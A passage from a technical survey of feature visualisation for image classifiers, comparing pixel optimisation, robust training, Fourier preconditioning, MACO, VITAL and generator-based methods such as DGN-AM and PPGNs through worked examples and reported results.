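All these constraints act mainly on small neighbourhoods, so they do little to produce whole objects. An image for "bell pepper" may contain several pieces of pepper, because another patch of shiny green skin anywhere in the image raises the activation. Nguyen and colleagues ask whether the network has learned the shape of the whole vegetable. Yosinski and colleagues offer some evidence that networks do learn larger structures, since their images of beetles were coherent across more than 100 pixels, which is hard to attribute to a blur only one pixel wide. Learned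 priors, such as generators, constrain the whole image much more strongly.

### A recipe for optimising pixels

*SALVE* combines most of these methods to visualise an SAE feature, and the table lists them in the same order. The paper does not give its ranges for scaling and rotation, so those values come from *Feature Visualization*.

| Step | Setting | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start from random noise | 224 × 224 pixels | If the image never changes, ReLUs may be blocking the gradient |
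| 2. Pad the border | 16 pixels with the value 0.5 | Artefacts along the edges suggest too little padding |
| 3. Jitter | 8 pixels | A regular grid or checkerboard suggests too little jitter |
| 4. Scale, then rotate | Factors from 0.95 to 1.05; angles from −5 to 5 degrees | Fine noise suggests too narrow a range; smearing near the border suggests too wide a one |
| 5. Crop and compute the activation | 224 × 224 pixels | Large swings between steps suggest that the transformations are too strong |
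| 6. Subtract the norm and total variation penalties | Weights chosen by trial | Saturated specks suggest weak penalties; a flat image with little activation suggests strong ones |
| 7. Update the image and return to step 2 | Step size and number of steps chosen by trial | Repeated falls in activation suggest too large a step; a steady rise at the end suggests too few steps |

For the last step, *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 updates of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable, with a learning rate of 0.05. These settings may not suit raw pixels because they were for Fourier coordinates, which describe an image as a sum of waves. Linse and colleagues optimised pixels directly, using steps of length 25, each of which changes a typical value in a 224 × 224 colour image by about 0.06.

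Yosinski and colleagues published a simpler recipe for pixels. After each gradient step, they shrank all values by 0.01%, and after every fourth step they applied a Gaussian blur with a width of one pixel. They had tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that complemented one another. For the class "gorilla", some of the four produced fine detail, others smooth shapes, and others only sparse outlines. All four used the same network and class, so these differences came from the regularisers. Before attributing a texture or a blank background to the unit, a researcher should check that it appears under several settings.

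### Networks trained to resist adversarial examples

Another approach is to change the network. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the error low even after the most harmful small change δ to each image:

minimise over θ the average of max L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the error on an image x with the label y. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) took seven gradient steps to find a harmful change of length 3 or less for each training image, then trained the network on the altered images.

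A linear unit, w · x, shows why adversarial training might produce cleaner visualisations. The most harmful input change of length ε lowers the unit's activation by ε‖w‖, so adversarial training discourages large weights unless they improve accuracy enough to offset this effect. The network becomes much less sensitive to weak, scattered patterns, so gradient ascent can no longer raise the activation with small amounts of noise and has to make larger, more visible changes. *Feature Purification* (2020) gives a related explanation. Ordinary training leaves "dense mixtures" in a network's features, which look meaningless to people, and adversarial training removes them. The theory does not yet cover networks with many layers, but the paper's images from a robust ResNet-34 fit the prediction.

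Engstrom and colleagues ran the same 200-step ascent, without any regulariser, on units in the penultimate layers of an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50. The ordinary network's images often resembled the starting image or contained abstract patterns. The robust network's images showed recognisable features, and a given unit produced the same feature whether the ascent started from noise or from a photograph. The test photographs that activated the unit most strongly also contained that feature, so it was probably not an artefact of the optimisation.

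Feature inversion supports the explanation. In the ordinary network, a small change to one photograph reproduced most of the activations of an unrelated one. In the robust network, Engstrom and colleagues needed a change far larger than those used in training to get close to the target activations. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) similarly reports that large adversarial changes targeting an ordinary network made images look like noisy originals, while changes targeting a robust network made them look like the target class.

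Optimised images from robust networks are also more informative. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked people to use optimised images to predict which of two photographs would activate a unit more. People did significantly better with images from a robust ResNet-50 than with those from an ordinary one, although dataset examples helped them far more than either.

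Robust training does not remove every problem. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) found that a robust ResNet-50's optimised images still differed clearly from natural ones. The researchers could also manipulate the network so that units throughout a layer produced almost identical images. Robust training also lowers accuracy. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, the robust network classified 57.90% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 76.13% for the ordinary one.

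Engstrom and colleagues argue that robust training is better than regularising the image, because a regulariser makes it hard to tell what came from the network and may hide features that the network uses. But robust training produces a different network, which may not use the same features as the original. It therefore cannot explain a classifier that is already in use, and is most useful to someone who has not yet trained a model.

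## Image coordinates and natural image statistics

An image can be described equally well by its pixel values or as a sum of waves. Gradient ascent can produce different pictures depending on which description it uses, even with the same network, objective and starting point.

The Fourier transform F converts an image into a sum of waves. Each wave is a pattern of light and dark stripes with its own direction and frequency (the number of stripes that fit across the image). Coarse patterns have low frequencies and fine noise has high ones. The inverse transform F⁻¹ adds the waves together to recover the original image.

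### One step in two sets of coordinates

Optimising an image's Fourier components instead of its pixels makes no difference by itself. Apart from a constant factor, the Fourier transform only rotates the coordinate axes, and the direction of steepest ascent does not depend on that rotation. Zhu and Cangelosi write the image as F⁻¹(z), optimise z, and credit this with suppressing fine noise. But plain gradient updates to z would change the image exactly as updates to the pixels do, so any benefit must come from rescaling the components or from an adaptive optimiser such as Adam.

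*Feature Visualization* rescales the frequency components so that they all have equal energy in natural images. Photographs have much more energy at low frequencies, so a simple approximation is to divide each coordinate by its frequency f. Let c be a component's strength in the image and z the coordinate that the optimiser changes, so c = z/f. If the gradient with respect to c is g, the gradient with respect to z is g/f. A step with learning rate ε changes z by εg/f, which changes c by εg/f².

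The table compares two components with equal gradients, using a step size of 0.1.

| Frequency | Gradient g | Change in c, unscaled | Change in z, scaled | Change in c, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

With scaled coordinates, one step of plain gradient ascent changes the image 100 times more in the first component than in the second. Adam's first step changes every z by about the same amount, so the ratio would be only 10.

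Rescaling the coordinates to improve an optimisation is a form of preconditioning. It slows the growth of fine detail, but a high-frequency pattern can still form if the gradient keeps pushing towards it for long enough. Blurring the gradient has a similar effect, whereas blurring the image also removes fine detail that has already formed.

### The same maxima, but a different result

Preconditioning cannot move a maximum, because an image's activation is the same in any coordinates and g/f is zero exactly where g is zero. It can change each maximum's basin of attraction, the set of starting images from which the ascent ends at that maximum.

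For example, suppose a unit responds to a coarse pattern of strength u (frequency 1) and to a fine pattern of strength v (frequency 10), but the two interfere with each other:

a = u + v − 3uv, with u and v between 0 and 1

This function has two maxima, the coarse pattern alone at (1, 0) and the fine pattern alone at (0, 1). Both have an activation of 1. The gradient is (1 − 3v, 1 − 3u), so at the starting point (0, 0.1) it is (0.7, 1).

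In unscaled coordinates, a first step of size 0.1 leads to (u, v) = (0.07, 0.2). The fine pattern's coefficient v stays larger than u, and once v exceeds 1/3 the gradient pushes u back down, so the ascent ends at (0, 1). In scaled coordinates, the first step leads to (0.07, 0.101). Here u exceeds 1/3 first, and the ascent ends at (1, 0). The final image shows a coarse pattern instead of a fine one, although the unit and the starting point are the same.

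It is unclear how often this happens in real networks. Preconditioning might only reach the same maximum as plain ascent in fewer steps. *Feature Visualization* reports that plain ascent keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that it is slow rather than stuck. But it also reports that preconditioning seems to reduce fine patterns even when every other regulariser is off, which points the other way. In practice, the ascent stops after a limited number of steps, so slowing the growth of noise is useful in either case.

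*Feature Accentuation* (2024) compares several ways of representing the image and recommends Fourier coordinates for most purposes. Its method starts from a photograph and exaggerates whatever activates the chosen unit, while a penalty keeps another layer's activations close to their original values.

### Decorrelating the colours

Frequency scaling does not account for correlations between colours, and the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together. *Feature Visualization* measures these correlations in the training set and removes them with a Cholesky decomposition, which writes the covariance matrix C as LLᵀ, where L is a triangular matrix. The optimiser changes new coordinates u, and the image's colours are Lu. By the chain rule, a gradient step of size ε in u changes the colours by εCg, which is the step along the ordinary colour gradient g multiplied by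 the covariance.

Suppose red and green each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8. If the gradient is (1, 0), plain ascent adds only red, while the preconditioned step changes the colours in the direction (1, 0.8), which mostly makes the image brighter. A purely red change requires a gradient that also pushes green down, such as (1, −0.8), which gives a change of (0.36, 0). Saturated colours therefore appear only when they consistently increase the unit's activation.

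### Fixing the magnitudes with MACO

Preconditioning worked well on GoogLeNet but not on many later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues used scaled Fourier coordinates to generate ten images for each ImageNet class from a vision transformer (ViT). On average, the images had far more energy at high frequencies than photographs. The researchers did not observe this in older networks such as VGG. They suggest that in very deep networks the boost to low frequencies is too weak to keep out fine patterns, however many random transformations are added. This is plausible, but a ViT differs from VGG in more than depth.

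Their method, MACO (magnitude-constrained optimisation), prevents high frequencies from gaining energy at all. It writes each Fourier component as r·e^(iφ). The magnitude r is the strength of the stripes and the phase φ is their position. The procedure is as follows:

1. Average the magnitude of each component over a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet. These values stay fixed and can be reused for other networks.
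2. Choose a starting phase for each component.
3. Build the image x = F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)).
4. Add a little random noise, then take a random crop, a quarter of the image on average, and resize it.
5. Feed the result to the network and use the gradient with respect to φ to update the phases.
6. Return to step 3, for 256 steps in total.

Changing a wave's phase only slides its stripes sideways. A sharp edge appears where many waves line up. Because the magnitudes also determine the image's length, MACO satisfies the length constraint from the two-pixel example. Unlike preconditioning, MACO changes the maxima, since the best image with natural magnitudes is rarely the best image overall.

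MACO also produces a transparency mask with almost no extra computation. It averages the pixel gradients over the whole run and hides the regions where they were weak.

Fel and colleagues justify fixing the magnitudes by citing research that people recognise objects mainly from phase, but one of the studies they cite describes rapid scene categorisation as "an amplitude-based process". A natural spectrum is a weak constraint, since an image with random phases can satisfy it and still look nothing like a photograph.

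The 2023 evaluation used 500 class images per network and three measures. The first is the distance, in the network's intermediate layers, between an image and photographs of its class. The second, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the features of the whole set of generated images with those of photographs. Lower is better for both. The third is the share of images that other classifiers assign to the intended class, averaged here over six classifiers. Each cell gives the result for scaled Fourier coordinates, then for MACO.

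| Network | Distance to class photographs | FID | Recognised by other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,815 → 1,473 | 250 → 231 | 40% → 81% |
| ViT | 1,817 → 1,097 | 258 → 242 | 40% → 64% |
| ResNetV2 | 1,837 → 1,248 | 318 → 313 | 38% → 91% |

MACO's images were much easier for other networks to recognise, but their FID hardly improved. A separate test on FlexiViT suggests that the fixed magnitudes were not the main reason for the better scores. Without the mask, crops and noise, MACO's FID rose from 211 to 325, slightly worse than the 313 for Fourier coordinates without transformations. The average logit also rose, from 5.1 to 11.7, so the more realistic images activated the network less.

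Researchers still use MACO, sometimes for other purposes. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) adapts this kind of optimisation to find an image for which the input to a classifier's last layer is zero and so carries no information. Such an image can serve as a neutral background in attribution tests that remove parts of a photograph.

Optimised images with natural magnitudes can still work poorly for transformers. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) found the six neurons that contributed most to the prediction for each of 1,000 test photographs, then used MACO to make an image that excited all six. ResNet-50 assigned 92% of these images to the class it had predicted for the photograph, but a ViT did so for only 11%. With SAE features instead of neurons, the ViT's figure rose to 99%, while ResNet-50's fell to 83%. The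 choice of target evidently mattered more than the spectrum for the ViT.

### Matching the activations of real images with VITAL

MACO makes one statistic of the image natural. *VITAL* instead makes the network's activations resemble those caused by real images, and does not directly maximise the chosen unit. For a class, the method works like this:

1. Select 50 random training photographs of the class as references.
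2. Run them through the network. For each channel in several layers, sort the activations from all positions by size, then average the sorted lists over the photographs.
3. Start from a random image and sort its activations in the same way.
4. Compare the smallest activation with the smallest in the averaged list, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. The loss is the mean squared difference, added up over the layers.
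5. Use the gradient of this loss to update the image, shifting it slightly at each step.

Suppose a channel has four positions and its averaged list is 0, 0, 1, 3, so photographs typically contain one strong copy of the pattern. The current image gives 2.8, 2.0, 3.2 and 3.0, so it contains four copies. Sorting assigns these positions the targets 0, 0, 3 and 1, for a loss of about 4. The update therefore keeps the third copy and weakens the others, whereas ordinary activation maximisation would strengthen all four.

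For a unit inside the network, the references are the image patches that activate it most strongly, each from a different photograph. Patches that show a bird's beak may also show grass, so VITAL multiplies each activation by its relevance to the chosen unit before sorting. It calculates relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that traces a unit's response backwards through the network. Grass may activate many channels, but the image does not need to reproduce those activations if they contribute little to the beak unit. Grouping the patches before the optimisation can also separate the meanings of a polysemantic unit. For one channel, this produced separate images of a burrito and a dog's body.

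The evaluation covered five ImageNet networks. The table shows how often each network assigned an image to its intended class, the FID, and how often CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, chose the right class name. Each cell gives the result for MACO, then for VITAL, except in the last column, which shows how often CLIP labelled real photographs correctly.

| Network | Recognised by the network | FID | Recognised by CLIP | Photographs recognised by CLIP |
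|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29.4% → 99.9% | 361 → 59 | 12.9% → 66.6% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 66.1% → 100.0% | 62.6 → 3.9 | 7.2% → 63.5% | 65.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 9.2% → 99.9% | 1.8 → 0.27 | 9.3% → 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ViT-L-16 | 44.3% → 99.8% | 947 → 126 | 3.9% → 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 24.9% → 89.6% | 2,319 → 147 | 17.5% → 56.0% | 65.8% |

The CLIP results are the most convincing because CLIP played no part in making the images. The FID scores are a less independent test, since VITAL's loss already reduces differences between activation distributions. They also cannot be compared between rows, because each row uses a different network's features.

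The choice of features used to compute FID can reverse a ranking. DeepInversion, which maximises a class score while matching the averages and variances of activations, had a better FID than VITAL with DenseNet's own features (0.20 against 0.27) but a worse one with ResNet-50's features (93 against 79).

MACO's low scores may be partly due to the settings used. When the VITAL researchers increased the image width from 224 to 1,024 pixels, the share of MACO's images that ResNet-50 recognised fell from 29.4% to 2.1%. But the researchers found the larger images easier to read.

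VITAL also outperformed Fourier coordinates and MACO on 90 units inside ResNet-50. The test compared generated images with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. The chance that a generated image activated the unit more strongly than a photograph from this set was 56% for VITAL, 31% for Fourier coordinates and 26% for MACO. This is surprising because Fourier coordinates and MACO are the methods designed to maximise activation. Their optimisation apparently stopped well short of the maximum.

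VITAL's main weakness is spatial structure. Sorting discards positions, so an image can have the right amount of each pattern in the wrong places. The researchers report unrealistic structure in images of a Persian cat and a husky, and difficulty with complex scenes such as an ambulance. Speed is a smaller concern, since VITAL takes about 40 seconds to produce a class image, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO. Visualising a unit inside the network takes VITAL longer, at two to three minutes.

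### What realism scores fail to measure

Realism scores compare generated images with photographs. They do not measure whether an image shows what the network uses, and a method can improve its score by obscuring that information.

Suppose every training photograph of one dog breed has a faint, fine-grained watermark, and the classifier relies on it. An image dominated by the watermark would reveal the problem but score badly, while a natural-looking image of a perfect dog without the watermark would score well despite being a poor explanation. MACO could show the watermark only faintly, because it fixes the magnitudes at their average over all the photographs. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may need to depart from the natural spectrum, especially to reveal spurious features. *Feature Accentuation* gives a similar warning about its own penalty.

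VITAL's image of the mushroom class "agaric" illustrates the conflict. The standard method, which does not use relevance for classes, produced a whole mushroom. With relevance, the stem disappeared, leaving mainly the cap and the colour of its spores. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between making an image easy for people to interpret and keeping it faithful to the network's reasoning. The whole mushroom would score higher on most realism measures, even though the stem seems to matter little to the classifier.

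Methods that produce natural-looking images can still reveal spurious features. VITAL's images for the units most relevant to "pineapple" showed groups of fruit, which suggests that the network had learned the typical setting as well as the pineapple. The groups appeared because they were common in the training photographs. A method based on reference images can reveal a spurious feature only if those images contain it.

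The references can also introduce errors that some scores do not reflect. The VITAL paper reports a test in which photographs from other classes were deliberately added to the reference sets for ResNet-50. With 20 such photographs, CLIP recognised 47% of the resulting images instead of 67%, but ResNet-50 still recognised 99.9%. High accuracy on the network under study therefore does not show that an image represents its class well or that people could recognise it. ConvNeXt recognised every image from a method called plug-in inversion, while CLIP recognised only 2% of them.

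Some scores do not involve the network under study. Zhou and colleagues compared methods on 100 SAE features using two automatic measures of image quality. One measure ranked a baseline labelled MACO above a method that steers a diffusion model through its text prompt, and the other reversed the order. Zhou and colleagues stress that interpretability is not the same as realism, and warn that a preference for natural images can exclude unnatural patterns that the network uses.

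Even a realistic change to a real photograph can mislead. *Feature Accentuation* optimised a photograph of an iguana to increase the logits that the photograph suppressed most, including "school bus". This altered the image substantially, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. The paper therefore adds an attribution map, which hides changes in regions that did not contribute to the original response.

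Editing real photographs is a more direct test. If an optimised image suggests that a classifier relies on a watermark to recognise a class, a researcher can add the watermark to photographs of other classes and measure how much the first class's logit rises. The test works even if the optimised image looks unnatural. It helps to generate optimised images both with and without a realism constraint, because a pattern that appears only without the constraint may be meaningless noise or a spurious feature that the constraint suppressed.

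## Optimising the latent code of a generator

Scattered pieces of objects appear even in optimised images with natural colours and frequencies, and a generator can help prevent them. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues used a generator for activation maximisation in a method called deep generator network activation maximisation (DGN-AM). The optimisation changes only the latent code, while the weights of the generator and the network under study stay fixed.

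### From code to activation and back

The quantity to maximise is a(G(h)), where the code h has 4,096 numbers and x = G(h) is the generated image. Backpropagation runs through both networks in reverse. It finds how the activation depends on each pixel, as in ordinary activation maximisation, and then how each pixel depends on each number in the code. The chain rule combines the two:

∂a/∂h_k = Σ over all pixels i of (∂a/∂x_i) · (∂x_i/∂h_k)

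Each number in the code usually affects many pixels, so its gradient is a weighted sum over the image. Fine noise in the pixel gradient tends to cancel in this sum, unless the generator can produce that noise. The search is also narrower than the length of the code suggests. Wang and Ponce (2026) note in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* that about 500 of the 4,096 dimensions account for the variation in this generator's images.

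DGN-AM maximises a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖, with λ = 0.005. It also clips each number in the code to the range from 0 to 3σ, where σ is that number's standard deviation over a set of photographs. Both keep the code close to the codes that photographs produce, and Nguyen and colleagues report that clipping improved the images substantially. They chose λ, the learning rate and the number of steps by random search and kept the settings that gave the best-looking images. Since they found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its image was, these settings are not necessarily those that activate units most.

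The two-pixel unit, ReLU(2x1 − x2), shows a drawback that a prior can have. Suppose a generator can produce only images with two equal pixels, so G(h) = (h, h). The pixel gradient is (2, −1) and h changes both pixels at the same rate, so the gradient with respect to h is 2 − 1 = 1. The ascent therefore brightens both pixels until the image reaches length 1, even though brightening x2 alone would lower the unit's activation.

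| Search space | Best image of length 1 | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| All images | (0.894, −0.447) | 2.236 |
| Images the generator can draw | (0.707, 0.707) | 0.707 |

The prior reduces the activation by about two-thirds. It also hides the unit's preference for a dark second pixel, so a viewer might conclude that the unit responds to overall brightness.

The generator used in DGN-AM has a far wider range. Xiao and Kreiman used their genetic algorithm to search its codes for images that strongly activate units in CaffeNet, an eight-layer ImageNet classifier almost identical to AlexNet. The highest goldfish logit among more than 1.4 million ImageNet photographs was 40.55, while a generated image reached 72.42. The generator is evidently less restrictive than a large collection of photographs, though even stronger images may exist outside its manifold.

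### How the generator learned to draw

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, trained the generator to run part of a classifier backwards. They fed each ImageNet training photograph x to the classifier and recorded its activations h = E(x) in fc6, the first fully connected layer. The generator then had to redraw the photograph from h. Its training minimised a weighted sum of three losses:

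- **Pixel loss:** ‖G(h) − x‖²
- **Feature loss:** ‖C(G(h)) − C(x)‖², where C computes the activations of the last convolutional layer after pooling
- **Adversarial loss:** −log D(G(h)), where D is a second network, the discriminator, which learns at the same time to estimate the probability that an image is a real photograph

The pixel loss alone produces blurry averages, as it did in Dosovitskiy and Brox's 2015 inversion network. If the photograph shows black and white stripes, a uniform grey image is wrong by half the range at every pixel, while perfect stripes shifted by one stripe width are wrong by the full range. The feature loss penalises small shifts less.

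Dosovitskiy and Brox removed each loss in turn to see what it contributed. Without the adversarial loss, the images were very noisy. Without the feature loss, they were sharp but did not show the objects in the original photographs. Removing the pixel loss did the least harm, but it made training less stable and caused artefacts along the borders.

Nguyen and colleagues compared generators trained on codes from four of the classifier's layers. Codes from convolutional layers gave repeated fragments, while codes from fully connected layers gave coherent objects, with fc6 giving the best images. For redrawing photographs, convolutional codes do better. They suggest that the difference arises because the optimisation has to create the code from scratch. Each number in a convolutional code describes a small region, so nothing coordinates the regions to produce one robin rather than four, whereas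 a number in fc6 can describe the whole scene.

The choice of fc6 also makes the prior better suited to CaffeNet than to other networks. If the generator inverted the layer perfectly, an image G(h) would produce the activations h in fc6, and CaffeNet's last two layers would compute every class logit from h. Optimising a CaffeNet logit would then amount to finding the fc6 activations for which those two layers give a high logit, and generating the corresponding image. The real inversion is imperfect, but the generator still has an advantage with CaffeNet.

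### Other networks and hidden units

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the generator also worked for networks it had no connection with. It worked well for an AlexNet that classifies 205 kinds of place, although the generator had been trained only on ImageNet, which mostly shows objects. The images were less sharp for a network that recognises 101 human activities in video frames, possibly because its architecture was heavily modified or because its training data were very different from ImageNet.

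The method produced worse images for the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet than for CaffeNet, and worse still for ResNet-50, whose architecture differs most from CaffeNet's. Either the prior suits CaffeNet best, or the gradient becomes less useful as it passes through more layers. Xiao and Kreiman, whose search needs no gradient, tested 100 units in each of four layers of five deep networks, including a 269-layer ResNet. Generated images typically activated the units more than the best ImageNet photograph did, except in the early layers of two Inception networks. The generator can therefore produce strongly activating images even for networks very unlike CaffeNet, though these tests did not measure whether people could recognise what the images showed.

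For units inside the network, the images often agreed with those from an older method that used hand-designed priors, and had more realistic colours and textures. Animal and human faces were an exception because the generator renders them badly. A distorted face in an optimised image is therefore weak evidence that the unit responds to distorted faces.

Nguyen and colleagues then compared their images for units in the places classifier with labels that people had given the same units. People had based the labels on photographs, after moving a covering patch across each one to find the region that affected the unit. The two methods mostly led to the same conclusions. For a unit labelled as detecting television screens, the optimised images also showed people on the screen.

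Nguyen and colleagues checked whether the generator was reproducing memorised photographs. They compared each of a sample of optimised images with the closest training photograph of the same class, measuring distance in pixels and in the activations of all eight CaffeNet layers. They found no sign of copying.

### Plug and Play Generative Networks

The images DGN-AM generates for a given class tend to be very similar. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it kept producing a close-up of one plant against a green background. These images resemble the nine photographs that activate the unit most, but photographs picked at random from the class vary much more. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) increased the variety by adding a learned prior on the code, and called the resulting models PPGNs. They also interpreted activation maximisation probabilistically,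 with the aim of drawing varied samples from a distribution of images instead of finding one best image.

Let p(x) be the probability density of the image x among natural images, and let p(c | x) be the probability that the classifier assigns to class c. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of images of that class is

p(x | c) = p(x) · p(c | x) / p(c)

The numerator is the joint probability of the image and the class. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and p(c) drops out of the gradient because it does not depend on the image:

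∂log p(x | c)/∂x = ∂log p(x)/∂x + ∂log p(c | x)/∂x

A Langevin sampler repeatedly takes a small step along this gradient and adds random noise. Over many steps, it visits images roughly in proportion to their probability. Nguyen and colleagues gave each part its own step size, which worked better in practice:

x ← x + ε_class · ∂log p(c | x)/∂x + ε_real · ∂log p(x)/∂x + N(0, ε_noise²)

The class gradient moves the image towards the chosen class, and the realism gradient moves it towards natural images of any class. The last term adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε_noise to encourage variety. The derivation also gives a theoretical reason to maximise the log probability of a class instead of its logit.

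Earlier methods fit the same formula. For example, a Gaussian prior centred on zero with standard deviation s has log p(x) = −‖x‖²/(2s²) plus a constant. Its gradient is −x/s², which has the same effect as the norm penalty.

| Method | Prior | ε_class | ε_real | ε_noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | All images equally likely | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Norm penalty on pixels | Gaussian over images | 1 | λ | 0 |
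| DGN-AM | Gaussian over codes | 1 | λ | 0 |
| Best PPGN | Learned, over codes | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁷ |

Nobody can write down p(x) for natural images, or p(h) for their codes, but the update needs only the gradient of its logarithm. A denoising autoencoder can estimate that. This is a network R that learns to remove Gaussian noise of variance σ² from its input, and for small σ

∂log p(h)/∂h ≈ (R(h) − h)/σ²

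For example, suppose a code has one number, which follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has σ = 0.1. The best denoiser divides its input by 1.01. It turns 2 into about 1.98, a correction of −0.0198. Dividing this correction by σ² = 0.01 gives −1.98, while the true gradient of the log-density at that point is −2. Diffusion models rely on the same connection between denoising and probability.

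With σ² absorbed into the step size, the update for the code is

h ← h + ε_class · ∂log p(c | G(h))/∂h + ε_real · (R(h) − h) + N(0, ε_noise²)

The choice of autoencoder made a large difference. One that worked directly on pixels gave images that grew blurrier and barely changed over hundreds of steps. A separate seven-layer autoencoder for fc6 codes gave images much like those from DGN-AM. The best results came from using the generator and the classifier together as the autoencoder, R(h) = E(G(h)). The generator turns the code into an image, and the classifier computes a new code from that image. If a code is unrealistic, the generator tends to map it to a more realistic image, which makes the new code more realistic.

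Nguyen and colleagues varied ε_real for the class "planetarium". At zero, the image stayed essentially the same however long the process ran, as in DGN-AM. Small values made the image change from one planetarium to another, and large values produced generic images that no longer showed a planetarium.

The probabilistic interpretation fits the best PPGN only loosely. The method adds noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻¹⁷, for which the standard Langevin rule gives a step size of 5 × 10⁻³⁵, but it uses step sizes of 1 and 10⁻⁵. The noise is far too small to produce the variety in the images, which must come from the realism term and the different starting codes. The autoencoder was also trained without noise, so the formula for the gradient does not strictly apply. It is safer to regard the method as gradient ascent with a good learned regulariser than as a sampler that produces images in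 their true proportions.

Even so, the images were good for their time. Inception, a separate classifier, assigned 59.6% of them to the intended class, compared with 76.1% of real photographs. The figure was 10.1% for AC-GAN, an earlier generator that takes the class as an input, although its images were smaller. The PPGN images varied less than photographs. The average structural similarity between two images of the same class was 0.23, compared with 0.10 for photographs. The evaluation did not include DGN-AM, so the evidence that PPGNs give more variety than DGN-AM comes from looking at the images.

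The same procedure can show several kinds of image that activate a hidden unit. Nguyen and colleagues applied it to a CaffeNet unit previously identified as a face detector, running it from ten starting points for 200 steps each. They discarded images that did not activate the unit strongly relative to the other units in its layer, then chose 400 of the rest at random. These included human faces at various angles, dog faces and masks, but also houses whose windows resembled eye sockets. The houses are the most useful result because they suggest a mistake the network might make on real photographs.

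### Telling the generator's contribution from the network's

The main objection to this approach is that a viewer cannot tell which parts of an image came from the generator and which from the network under study. *Feature Visualization* makes this point about learned priors in general, and describes a trade-off. Weak regularisation avoids misleading correlations but reveals less about how the network behaves on real inputs, while strong regularisation gives realistic images that may contain things that do not affect the unit. Nguyen and colleagues accept in their 2019 survey that a powerful prior may increase the risk of misleading images.

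In the two-pixel example, the problem is so serious that optimisation with the generator (h, h) cannot distinguish the unit ReLU(2x1 − x2) from a different unit, ReLU(x1). Both units have an activation of h, so optimisation gives the same best image and the same activation for each.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the objection by training three networks with CaffeNet's architecture. Each learned 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered versions of them. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and reassembled in random order for the first network, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. The generator was the same as before and had not been trained on any of these alterations. The images it produced for the altered classes nevertheless showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail, while those for the ordinary classes often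 looked normal.

The generator therefore does not force natural colours or whole objects onto every image. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* attributes this flexibility to the training on fc6 codes. Codes that training never covered can produce images that resemble no object. But the test used only alterations that affected whole images and that the generator proved able to draw, so it provides little evidence about small details in single images or patterns outside the generator's range. Patterns outside that range would be missing from the results without any warning.

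Nguyen and colleagues trained CaffeNet on 10% and 25% of the ImageNet photographs. The two resulting networks classified their training photographs perfectly but reached only 20.2% and 31.5% accuracy on new ones, compared with 57.4% for the standard network. The images from these weaker networks were recognisable but worse than those from the standard network, which also suggests that the generator alone does not determine image quality.

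Optimised images can suggest a flaw in a network, but tests on real inputs can confirm it more convincingly because the generator plays no part in them. The 2019 survey describes an attempt to generate an image that a captioning network would label "A bird is sitting on a branch". The results showed branches and trees but no birds. The researchers then edited the bird out of a photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird. In another case, they optimised videos for an activity-recognition network and got frames with no continuity between them. They then found that shuffling the frames of real videos had little effect on the network's answers.

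Another approach is to repeat the optimisation with a second generator. Wang and Ponce compared the DGN-AM generator with BigGAN, which produces much more realistic objects. BigGAN's distance from ImageNet photographs, measured by FID, was 10, compared with 197 for the DGN-AM generator. BigGAN is also less flexible. When Wang and Ponce used it to reproduce random photographs, it tended to produce objects whatever the photograph showed. In convolutional networks, the DGN-AM generator produced higher activations than BigGAN at every layer tested, including the final classification layer, so it was better for finding what units respond to most strongly.

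Wang and Ponce's main experiments used neurons in macaque monkeys. Optimising images for one recording site produced a brown curved surface with the DGN-AM generator and a bird-like creature on grass, with a similar curve in its neck, with BigGAN. The two images produced about the same response, so the curve is a better guess at what the site prefers than the bird. But across all sites, the evidence for shared features was modest. The average similarity between the two generators' images was 0.414 when both came from the same site and 0.397 when they came from different sites, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Units in artificial networks showed the same pattern. They recommend using several generators to avoid reading too much into the features that one generator tends to produce.

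In the two-pixel example, a second generator that draws only images of the form (h, −h) can distinguish the two units. Its best image of length 1 is (0.707, −0.707), which raises ReLU(2x1 − x2) to 2.121, three times the value from the first generator. ReLU(x1) stays at 0.707 with both generators. The first pixel is bright in both images for both units, and only the change in activation shows which unit also responds more strongly when the second pixel is dark.

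## Diffusion models as image priors

Text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion are trained on a huge collection of captioned images, so they can generate far more kinds of scene than the ImageNet generators used in DGN-AM and PPGNs. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors that guide each denoising step.

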